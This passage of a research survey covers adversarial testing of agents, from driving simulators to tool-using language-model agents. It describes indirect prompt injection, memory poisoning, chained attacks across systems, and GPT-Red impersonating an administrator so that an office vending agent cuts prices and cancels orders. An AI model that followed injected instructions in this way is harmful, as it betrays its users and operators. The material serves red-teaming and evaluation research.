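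The language model writes six candidate rewards and AED trains adversaries with each, but a person chooses the best by watching videos of the accidents. Even with the chosen reward, only 37% of episodes in one example were the intended left-lane-change accidents, while 62% were accidents for which the tested car wasn't responsible or that were otherwise ineffective. AED then trains a second reward to score the intended accidents above the rest, which raised their share to 89%.

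Qiu and colleagues compared AED with VDARS, an adversary with a single reward written by experts. Over three training runs, AED found all three types of accident or nearly so, while VDARS usually found one or two. The comparison favours AED because it used a different reward in each run and was given the three types as targets, but it still shows how strongly the reward affects which failures an adversary finds. Against one driving program on a highway with three hostile cars, VDARS caused rear-end collisions in 1.5% of episodes and AED in 96%. Against another program on a roundabout, however, VDARS caused them in 14% of episodes and AED in 3%.

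ARCS, the method in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, uses language models instead of a person to write and revise the adversary's reward. One model writes four candidate rewards, ARCS briefly trains an adversary with each, and a second model uses the training records to pick the best reward. The first model then revises it, and the process settles after four rounds. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 51% of matches with the win-or-lose reward of Gleave and colleagues and 80% with the reward the language model wrote. Extra training focused on the critical states raised this to 85%.

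The paper attributes the gain to rewards tailored to each target's weaknesses. The gain may also have a simpler explanation, because most of the Sumo reward is for keeping balance, controlling the ring and unsettling the opponent, which would help against almost anyone. The higher win rates show that a more detailed reward makes a stronger adversary, but not that the adversary finds more kinds of failure.

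### What a validity rule throws away

One CARS experiment shows why some rule on valid attacks is necessary. Xiao and colleagues tested a version of CARS whose network could represent only one likely course of action at a time. When they removed every scenario with physically unrealistic movement, only 25% of this version's avoidable collisions remained, compared with 97% for the full version.

But a rule can also discard real failures. On roundabouts, the share of CARS's collisions that the main driver model would have avoided fell to 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues note that the model responds mainly by braking, which helps less when cars approach from the side. The rule would wrongly class a crash as unavoidable if the model couldn't avoid it but a human driver could have steered clear.

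RSS evaluates the car's response only once the situation has become dangerous, so a car that approaches a crowded crossing too fast and then brakes correctly can count as blameless. The most useful collision in the original AST study of the crossing came from a car that ignored people on the pavement. The RSS reward might have excluded that collision, depending on the settings.

*FREA* (2024) builds the restriction into the adversary. It estimates which situations the tested car can still escape and guides the adversary to keep the car within them. The adversary mostly produces near misses. If the estimate wrongly treats an escapable situation as inescapable, the adversary will avoid it and the tester will never see what the car does there.

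Applying the rule against unavoidable failures after the search would preserve evidence of them, but it may leave no other failures to study. If Corso and colleagues had deleted the unavoidable failures from the 25 they found with ordinary adaptive stress testing, none would have remained. The rule has to be part of the reward to steer the search towards avoidable failures, and a second search without it can show what the rule excludes.

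## How are attack spaces built for language-model agents that use tools?

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools such as a web search, an email account or a terminal. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to reorder printer paper from the cheapest supplier. The model writes a tool call to search for suppliers. The program runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model then rereads the whole conversation and writes its next call, perhaps to open a supplier's page. This cycle repeats until the model has placed the order and replied to the user.

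The policy of such an agent is π(aₜ | hₜ), where aₜ is its next tool call or reply. The history hₜ contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages and all earlier calls and results. A false tool result stays in the history, so a single one can affect every later step. The delivery robot chose each move from its current reading alone, so the adversary had to send a new false reading for every decision it wanted to change.

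### Where an adversary can get in

The three attack surfaces carry over to the office assistant.

| Surface | In the office assistant | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The results that tools return | A false price in the search results |
| Environment | Web pages, files, databases and stored notes | A supplier adds text to its own page |
| Another agent | The user, a colleague or another AI agent | A colleague emails a misleading request |

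The boundaries are less clear than for the robot. A supplier's edit to its page is a real change in the world, but it reaches the agent as a tool result, and so does a colleague's email. The agent can't tell from a single result whether the page has changed or somebody has tampered with the search tool's output. Reading the page by another route could show which happened, because only a real change would appear there too.

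A tool result can be accurate in every detail and still contain an instruction that the model may follow as if it came from the user, which is called an indirect prompt injection. A position reading can mislead the robot about where it is, but it can't give the robot a new destination. Injection also makes the usual budget hard to apply, because one added sentence can change the agent's entire task while barely changing the page. Designers instead limit where, how much and how often the adversary may write.

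Memory is especially hard to classify. Some agents save notes for later tasks, and when an agent reads back a false note, that note is part of its environment. But the agent may have written the note itself after an earlier attack, and may now treat it as reliable.

Developers also divide the inputs by authority. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", in which a model should put system and developer instructions above the user's and give tool results the least authority. An attack succeeds when text with less authority overrides an instruction with more. For example, a user's message might override the developer's instructions, which is a direct prompt injection, or text on a web page might override the user's instructions.

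### Malicious users and malicious content

In the testing framework DoomArena, the tester specifies which component the adversary controls, which attack to use there and what counts as success. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) used it to attack simulated customer-service agents built on two models that are now old. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Adversary controls | Tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
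|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Airline | 29.3% | 2.7% |
| The product catalogue | Retail | 34.8% | 39.1% |
| Both | Retail | 70.8% | 39.5% |

Claude looks much safer than GPT-4o when tested only with malicious users, but slightly less safe when tested only with catalogue attacks. The ranking therefore depends on the test, but the table doesn't prove that the attack surface is the reason, because the tests also differed in their goals and agents. The malicious users sought undeserved compensation from an airline agent, while the catalogue attacks sought customers' personal details from a retail agent with a different design.

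The tasks alone can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. In a separate test, Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in pop-up advertisements on two websites. The same type of attack on the same surface succeeded against Claude in 88.5% of tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit and in 42.7% on a shopping site.

The 70.8% rate for both attacks together also needs careful interpretation, because Boisvert and colleagues counted only trials in which the conditions for both had arisen. They found signs that the attacks interact. The malicious user's attempt to get a refund rarely worked unless the catalogue's attack also succeeded. Both attacks succeeded more often when the customer wanted to cancel an order, and both failed more often when the customer wanted to return a product.

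Adding the malicious user barely changed the attack success rate against Claude, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 48.4% to 12.6%. A tester who recorded only successful attacks would have missed this drop.

### One edit and many attempts

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, is a language model trained to find prompt injections. In a typical exercise, it is allowed to change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few unprivileged files, such as downloaded reports, but not files that hold the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content where its text will go. Programs and other language models check properties of the attack such as its format or length, and an invalid attack earns no reward.

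These limits represent an attacker who controls part of a web page but not the search tool. Wallace and colleagues point out that without these limits, an adversary can "cheat" by editing parts of the agent's run that no real attacker could reach.

GPT-Red has more access to the target. It can try an attack, read what the target did, revise the text and try again, up to a limit. Only the attack it finally submits counts. It sometimes gets the target's whole run, and often the probabilities the target assigned to each token. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but outsiders attacking a finished product would usually see less.

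To measure the value of this feedback, Wallace and colleagues tested another language model, which had no special training as an attacker, under two conditions with the same number of queries. In one condition it made independent attempts, and in the other it made them in sequence and learned from each result. The sequential attempts succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. Both conditions allowed the same attacks, so the difference came from how the model searched.

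A hypothetical example shows why the gap should widen with more attempts. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise its next chance by two percentage points, that probability rises to 78%. After two attempts, the probabilities are almost the same, at 10% and 12%.

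### Training against many targets

GPT-Red trains by self-play with a group of target models that learn at the same time. Each round starts with an ordinary task, a target and a place for the attack. GPT-Red practises on the target and submits its attack, and the target then resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red receives a reward if it causes the specified failure, and the target receives one for resisting and finishing its task. Both models then update, so an attack that worked earlier may stop working.

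In preliminary runs with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as the first Go adversary settled on the scoring exploit. Wallace and colleagues therefore added more targets, especially ones robust to different attacks. No single attack worked well against all of them, so the attacker had to look for each target's weaknesses. A mixed group of targets makes varied attacks necessary for success, unlike exploration bonuses and archives, which reward variety directly.

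They tested the idea by training an early version of the attacker against nine frozen models and replaying the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many of them failed there, so the attacker had adapted to its targets. This is good evidence that the attacks vary from target to target, but it doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the attacker finds in any one target, which is what a company testing a single product needs to know.

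Wallace and colleagues then compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could query the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

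According to a footnote, GPT-Red isn't better than people in every way, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The competition test could not have shown this advantage because it kept the existing scenarios and replaced only the text of the attack. It therefore didn't test the ability to identify where an agent might be vulnerable.

GPT-Red succeeded against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, a setting quite unlike its usual exercises. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as an administrator in messages to the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

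### A target trained on the attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model against prompt injection at the time. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. Resistance to a family of direct attacks that imitate the target's reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. On other attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

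The lowest attack rates may not hold against new attackers, since KataGo's hardened version also resisted earlier adversaries and then lost to new ones. GPT-Red could adapt its text to GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had been trained with models only up to GPT-5.5, so a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. However, the test left out the safeguards around the model in a real product, so actual attackers may do worse than GPT-Red did.

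### Attacks that cross from one system to another

GPT-Red usually places one piece of text in one run, but some failures need several steps. For example, testing a support system and a billing system separately would miss an attacker who gets a customer number from the support system, where revealing it looks harmless, and then uses it to request a refund from the billing system.

*DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) searches for sequences of attacks, using a library of 1,986 short attacks across 349 simulated environments. Some gather information, some prepare a weakness for later use and others do the damage. There are about 31 quadrillion (1,986⁵) sequences of five attacks, so DREAM builds each sequence one step at a time. A language model called the Conductor narrows the library to 20 or 30 candidates, favouring attacks that have worked well before, use information already collected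 or reach a new system. If a step fails, it goes back and tries another.

DREAM keeps a shared record of what the target has revealed and uses it to fill in the details of later attacks. The adversary carries information between environments, so the target doesn't have to make the connection itself. The attack sequences are long but fairly rigid, because DREAM combines attacks from templates, whereas GPT-Red can write any text that passes the checks.

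Across 12 models, attack success ranged from 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% for Qwen3-235B. According to the abstract, over 68% of long-chain exploits bypass existing defences, but the paper defines its success rate for individual steps. If five steps each succeeded 68% of the time, independently, the whole chain would succeed only 15% of the time. Real steps are not independent, so the step rate doesn't determine how often complete chains succeed. The rates also vary between the paper's tables. In a breakdown by type of risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 48% rather than 24%.

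Lu and colleagues also report that five-step attacks across five environments were 4.8 times as severe as static tests suggest. However, they measure severity by adding up each step's reward, with later steps discounted. Five equally harmful steps would therefore score up to five times as much as one, even if the steps were unrelated.

Lu and colleagues' plots show a steeper rise, from about 1.5 for one step to more than 10 for five. Later steps may therefore do more harm, as they argue. Selection could also contribute, because when a planned chain failed partway, they recorded only the longest part that had succeeded. The five-step group therefore contains only the attacks that went best.

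The same doubt applies to their finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the hardest model to attack but had the highest severity score for five-step chains, at 14.4. They suggest that a more capable model does more damage once an attack succeeds. But if only the strongest attacks succeed against a robust model, its average severity would be high for that reason alone.

### Do longer attacks find more?

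*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a single direct request with attacks in which an adversary adapted to the agent's behaviour over several steps. The targets were simulated research agents that could search the literature, propose materials, predict their properties and assess ways of making them. An attack succeeded only if the agent's final answer contained a complete procedure for producing something hazardous.

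The table gives the success rates for four models together and for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

| Attack | What the adversary uses | Cases per model | Four models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | One user message | 96 | 28.9% | 5.2% |
| Intent hijacking | Later user messages | 96 | 18.2% | 10.4% |
| Tool chaining | User messages that link several tool calls | 48 | 32.3% | 10.4% |
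| Objective drifting | Misleading evidence in tool results | 72 | 29.2% | 8.3% |
| Task injection | An instruction in a tool result | 96 | 21.1% | 3.1% |
| Memory poisoning | False notes in stored memory | 24 | 35.4% | 33.3% |

Together, the longer attacks succeeded in 24.6% of cases, slightly less often than direct requests. They could do worse because their attack spaces don't include the direct request. An attack counted only if it used its own route. For example, Yao and colleagues recorded memory poisoning only if the agent had read a false note from memory.

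Gemini was an important exception to the averages. A tester who used only direct requests would have found it fairly safe, with 5 successes in 96 cases, but memory poisoning succeeded in 8 of 24. For GPT-5.1, the success rate was slightly lower with memory poisoning (33.3%) than with direct requests (37.5%). Part of Gemini's increase might come from the setting rather than the attack, because agents had memory only in the benchmark version with the most tools, whereas the direct requests covered all four versions. Comparing the two attacks within that version would be fairer.

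The surfaces also represent different dangers. A direct request tests whether the agent refuses a user who wants something harmful. Attacks through tool results leave the user's task unchanged and test whether outside content can redirect the agent. A laboratory that trusts its staff but lets its agent read the open web could have more reason to worry about the second kind of attack, even if it succeeds less often.

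The results also depend on the attacker. When Yao and colleagues tried four language models as the adversary, the overall success rate ranged from 18.4% to 26.5%. The direct requests were fixed, so this variation probably came from the longer attacks. A weak adversary could therefore make long attacks look less dangerous than they are.

A low rate can also mean that the agent is bad at the task. Yao and colleagues ran the attacks on five existing chemistry agents, along with matching harmless requests. One version of the agent ChemGraph produced a complete hazardous procedure in 1.5% of cases, but it completed only 4.9% of the harmless requests. SKY, an agent that writes recipes for making materials, completed 45.4% of the hazardous requests and 71.2% of the harmless ones. It explicitly refused 51 of 240 hazardous requests and one of 240 harmless ones, which is much better evidence that it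 recognised the hazard.

### Learning from the tools' results

An agent may agree to a harmful request and then fail to carry it out because it uses a tool incorrectly. An adversary that reads only the agent's replies can count the failed attempt as a success. *T-MAP* (2026) describes an adversary that acts as the user and learns from the tool calls that follow its requests.

Like MADRID, T-MAP is a quality-diversity search. Its archive has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight types of harm and eight styles of request. T-MAP adds a language model that guides the search by comparing a successful run with a less successful one and explaining what made the difference. It also adds a graph of which tool calls have followed one another, how often each transition worked and why any failures occurred, so that new requests can avoid sequences that lead to errors.

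The experiments used GPT-5-mini as the target, with five sets of tools: a code runner, a web browser, a file system, and the messaging services Slack and Gmail. Each method could try 300 requests per set, except the one that made a single pass through the archive. The table averages the final archives over the five sets. An attack is "realised" if the agent carried out the whole harmful task.

| Method | Refused | Realised | Distinct tool sequences in realised attacks |
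|---|---|---|---|
| One request per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated independent requests | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Refining each request from its own results | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Evolution without analysis of tool use | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

Results from the web browser show that the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of attack success. Ordinary evolution reduced the refusal rate there to 40.6%, but only 3.1% of its attacks achieved their purpose, compared with 37.5% of T-MAP's. In a separate experiment on all five sets, removing the graph of tool calls from T-MAP lowered the share of successful attacks from 58.4% to 45.7% and nearly doubled the share that ended in tool errors. Removing the comparison of runs instead lowered the share of successful attacks to 49.8% and raised refusals.

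T-MAP found more attacks, but the number of distinct tool sequences rose roughly in line with the success rate, so it did not clearly find more variety per success. Two distinct sequences may also exploit the same weakness. Tests in which the agent had two or three sets of tools at once give stronger evidence that T-MAP found different kinds of attacks. In those tests, 46% of the distinct sequences it found combined tools from more than one set, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods, although all the methods could have used such combinations.

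*T-MAP* notes that its sandboxes lacked the permission checks and user confirmations that real products often have. The measured rates therefore show what the model does without those external safeguards.

### Keeping a record of past attacks

Many search methods start from scratch on every task. PIMiner, introduced in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), keeps what it learned from earlier tasks without retraining the attacking model. It has three layers of memory. The short-term layer holds the attempts on the current task. The next summarises experience from other tasks with the same target and set of tests, and a long-term library describes strategies that may work on new targets.

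For each task, one language model selects up to three relevant strategies from a library, and another tries at most ten attacks, revising the attack text after each failure. When a set of tests is complete, a third model updates the library. It adds new strategies and widens the description of any that worked in an unexpected situation. It also records repeated failures as warnings about where a strategy doesn't work.

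PIMiner built its library from attacks on four models and then attacked nine, including some not used to build the library. The table gives its success rates within ten attempts against four of the nine, on two collections of prompt-injection tests.

| Target | IPIArena, 21 tests | AgentDojo, 30 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
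| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models PIMiner had practised on, though with different tests. The other three were new.

On a third collection, PIMiner succeeded in every test against the small model GPT-5-nano, while PAIR, an earlier method that keeps information only from the current task, succeeded in 1%. Much of that gap could come from the attacking model, because PIMiner used the powerful Claude Opus 4.7 and the figure for PAIR comes from an earlier study.

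A more informative experiment kept the attacking model the same in each comparison. Adding both the library and the memory of other tasks raised the average success rate on four new targets by about 20 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker, and by about 18 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The library and the memory each helped on their own. The library also worked for other attackers. When Wang and colleagues gave it to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacking model and GPT-4o-mini as the target, the success rate rose from 14% to 52%.

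The memory changes where PIMiner's search starts but doesn't allow any new kind of change, since PIMiner still writes text in the same places. This makes the result for Claude Opus 4.5, one success in each collection, hard to interpret. The model may be robust, or its weaknesses may differ from those of the four models that shaped the library. A library of past attacks could keep the search close to familiar failures, as starting from the cyclic attack did in Go.

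## Can adversarial search say how likely or how serious failures are?

A successful attack proves that an agent can fail, but before releasing it, developers also need to know how often it would fail in use and how much harm the failures would do. For example, a delivery robot that is late every week may be less of a problem than one that falls down the stairs once in ten years.

An adversary looks for the conditions in which the agent is most likely to fail, so counting its successes doesn't give the agent's failure rate in normal use. Testers can correct for this if they know how often each condition comes up in the search relative to normal use. Uesato and colleagues tested methods for finding failures and estimating their rate on a simulated racing car and a humanoid that has to stay standing.

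### Learning from weaker agents

Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x, the track or pose the adversary chooses. If testers knew f, they could find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the agent from the x where f is highest. But they have to learn f from examples, and the fully trained agents rarely fail, so they have few failures to learn from.

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on episodes recorded while the agent was still learning and failed more often. The network predicts the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. This works only if the weaker versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the finished one. Its predictions of how often the finished agent fails can be far off and still be useful, as long as they rank the starting conditions correctly.

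The search draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent only from the one that the network rates most dangerous, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives medians for five agents per task.

| Task | Episodes to a failure, random | Episodes to a failure, guided | Time, random | Time, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

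Training the network took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. A simpler method, replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, needed about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five humanoids because the agent had learned to handle all those poses, although it still failed from others.

### From a search to a failure rate

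Importance sampling corrects for the search's preference for dangerous conditions. Let p(x) be the probability of x in use and q(x) its probability under the search. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σᵢ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent failed in test i and 0 otherwise. If the search produces a condition 1,000 times as often as normal use does, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure.

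This task requires testing less dangerous tracks as well as the most dangerous one. Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to √f(x) · p(x). If two tracks are equally common but one has 100 times the failure probability of the other, it should therefore get only ten times as many tests.

For driving, the guided search needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time, and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. Guidance reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the humanoid's failure rate by a factor of 34, whereas it had reduced the number needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,000. An accurate estimate requires samples from every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate, while a search can stop after finding one failure.

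The rate is useful for choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, and random testing found no failures in 36 of them. In a workshop paper on the study, they report that the version chosen by random testing typically fell once in 30,000 episodes, while the one chosen by guided search fell once in 100,000. The last version from training fell once in 50,000, so simply taking that one would have been better than choosing by random testing.

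### The region that the search never samples

Importance sampling can give a precise estimate that is badly wrong. Suppose an agent always fails in two regions of starting conditions and nowhere else. In use, it starts in region A with probability 1 in 100,000 and in region B with probability 1 in 10,000. The true failure rate is the sum, 11 in 100,000.

Now suppose the search draws half its tests from A and none from B. Each failure in A has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 1,000 tests the agent fails about 500 times, and the estimate is 500 × 0.00002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The true rate is eleven times higher. The tester can't detect this error from the results, because the standard error is only about 3% of the estimate and would shrink with more tests.

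The method is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail. Even then, estimates from short tests can average to the true rate while each one is far from it. If the search samples B once in a million tests, about 999 out of 1,000 testers who each run 1,000 tests will never see it and will still report a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. The remaining tester will see B once, with a weight of 100, and report a rate of about 10%.

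Uesato and colleagues argue that their search covered the possible failures well, because their estimates would have varied wildly if it had undersampled some of them. The example shows that this variation appears only once the search has hit the missing region. Their stronger evidence is a comparison with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, which few testers could run. On a new task, region B could be a kind of failure that the weaker agents never had, in which case the network would have learned to rate it as safe.

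Random testing is slow, but it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the failures are. If an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, the chance that it gets through 300,000 without failing is (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300,000 random episodes, which is more than the humanoid needed for its training, can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000.

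Exposing the mistake about region B would take far fewer random episodes. In 30,000 of them, the agent would fail about three times, whereas the guided estimate implies 0.3 failures. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both methods side by side and trusting the random estimate if random testing finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of episodes.

### Testing cars at the moments that matter

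An adversary that acts throughout an episode has a harder problem, since a crash may depend on a few moments among thousands. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained the traffic around a self-driving car. The other vehicles normally follow a model of human driving built from large sets of recordings. At dangerous moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre. The episode's weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all these decisions.

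"Dense" refers to the training data. The method discards every moment at which the other vehicles' choices could hardly change the chance of a crash, and joins up the rest. In a preliminary experiment with an adversary whose only goal was to cause as many crashes as possible, the method removed 99.3% of the time steps. The adversary learned to cause more crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

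On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 300 tests with the trained traffic and in about 1 in 6 million with natural traffic. The first figure therefore overstates the car's crash rate in natural traffic by a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the two estimates agreed. Estimating the rate to within about 30% took 91,000 tests with the trained traffic and 190 million with natural traffic.

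Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. To estimate its crash rate, they needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. For these tests they simplified the model of human driving, so the crash rates apply to that simplified traffic. The simulations also left out variables such as the weather.

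Feng and colleagues found one way a search can learn to avoid region B. They rewarded the adversary for making the estimate less variable, which in practice meant a penalty for each crash that grew with the crash's weight. Episodes without a crash brought no penalty. When the adversary learned only from its own episodes, it could escape the penalty by no longer producing the crashes that were hardest to evaluate, and the estimated crash rate came out too low. They solved this by collecting the training episodes with a fixed rule that made a hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time, whatever the adversary had learned.

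### Forecasting rare replies

Language models answer so many requests that a failure too rare to appear in testing can still occur every day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures from small tests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, even if no reply has done so, and then examine how this probability rises among the riskiest queries.

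They found that −log p for the riskiest query tends to fall as a power of the number of queries. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a tester who has tried 1,000 queries.

| Riskiest query in | −ln p | Probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

Every query in the test produces a harmful reply less than 2% of the time, but one of the next 100,000 queries is forecast to do so more than a third of the time.

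Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that finds no harmful replies gives only an upper limit on the risk.

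The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, so they don't cover attackers who change their approach after seeing how the model responds. The fit also uses only the ten riskiest queries. If none of them belongs to a rare but dangerous type, the forecast misses that type, just as the guided search missed region B.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to a model's replies to a single query. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample replies from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 replies they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many replies.

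Angell and colleagues also show that testing each request once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once with its most likely words. Over 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Wording mattered even more. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. The 1-in-a-million figure is less certain, because Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies, too few to confirm a probability that low.

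*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that can detect which regions of the real distribution a method misses. Xun and colleagues collected a billion replies from a small language model, found those that showed behaviours such as swearing, and compared them with the output of methods designed to produce such replies with less computing. None of the methods both saved computing and matched the real distribution well. Special prompts and altered activations produced replies that stayed far from it even with more computing. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples came closer, but required finding those examples first by ordinary sampling. Xun and colleagues point out that some earlier studies judged a method by its own samples, which can't reveal what it rarely produces.

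In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model. They sample from it and repeatedly shift their sampling effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure. Harmful replies that begin innocently could still be hard to find this way.

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed in a particular test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say it depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack, the judge that decides what counts as a success, and how testers combine repeated attempts. The last can change the rate greatly, since an attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

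To estimate risk from this rate, developers also need to know how often people would attack. Suppose two office assistants each read 10 million web pages a month. The first obeys 40% of the malicious instructions it meets, but attackers have planted them on only one page in a million, so it obeys four a month. The second obeys only 4%, but attackers have planted them on one page in 10,000, so it obeys 40 a month. GPT-Red's success rates measure how often attacks work once an attacker controls a page, not how many pages attackers control.

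Importance sampling requires p(x), the probability of each disturbance x, and can't supply it. Engineers can estimate p(x) by measuring how often a sensor gives a wrong reading or a driver cuts in, but the frequency of deliberate attacks depends on people, who may attack more once they learn that it works. An adversary's most damaging false observations have no p(x) unless somebody specifies how likely an intruder is to send them.

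A low success rate is also hard to interpret. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test without failures should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model's rate of harmful replies is either 1% or 0.5%. Finding no failures on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. At 0.001% and 0.0005%, it provides practically no evidence for either rate.

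A skilled adversary can do better than a fixed list of prompts, but only if it succeeds much more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, so one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both, its result would not help the tester tell which kind of model they had. Published success rates rarely include the rate against acceptable models, and measuring it would require models already known to be acceptable.

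### Which harms count

The failure rate counts every failure equally, however severe. In Uesato and colleagues' driving experiment, for instance, any contact with a wall counted as a failure. Testers can instead estimate expected harm by multiplying each weighted failure by the damage it does, but a search that misses a region then affects the estimate differently.

Suppose the delivery robot has the same two failure regions as before, A with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and B with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In one region the robot falls down the stairs, which costs $10,000, and in the other it drops the parcel, which costs $10. The search again never samples B.

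| Where the robot falls | True cost per delivery | Estimated cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | $0.101 | $0.10 |
| Region B | $1.0001 | $0.0001 |

The estimated failure rate is eleven times too low in both cases. The estimated cost is almost right if the falls are in A, but 10,000 times too low if they are in B. Rewarding an adversary for any failure does not steer it toward the region where failures cost more. Rewarding it for damage does, though it may then miss small failures that are common enough to add up.

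Feng and colleagues partly measured how serious the failures were. They applied the weights to crash type and to the difference in speed at impact, and the results matched those from natural traffic within the precision of the test. The speed difference is only a proxy for injury, but it separates a scrape from a serious crash.

Whether a reply counts as a serious failure also depends on the threshold the tester chooses. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A lower threshold would raise the failure rate without any change in the model.

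For one kind of adversary, the budget has an exact meaning in terms of risk. In *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021), the adversary can multiply the probabilities of the possible next states, as long as the product of its multipliers over an episode never exceeds a budget η. For a fixed policy, the best such adversary reduces the average reward to the average over the worst 1/η of normal episodes, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk.

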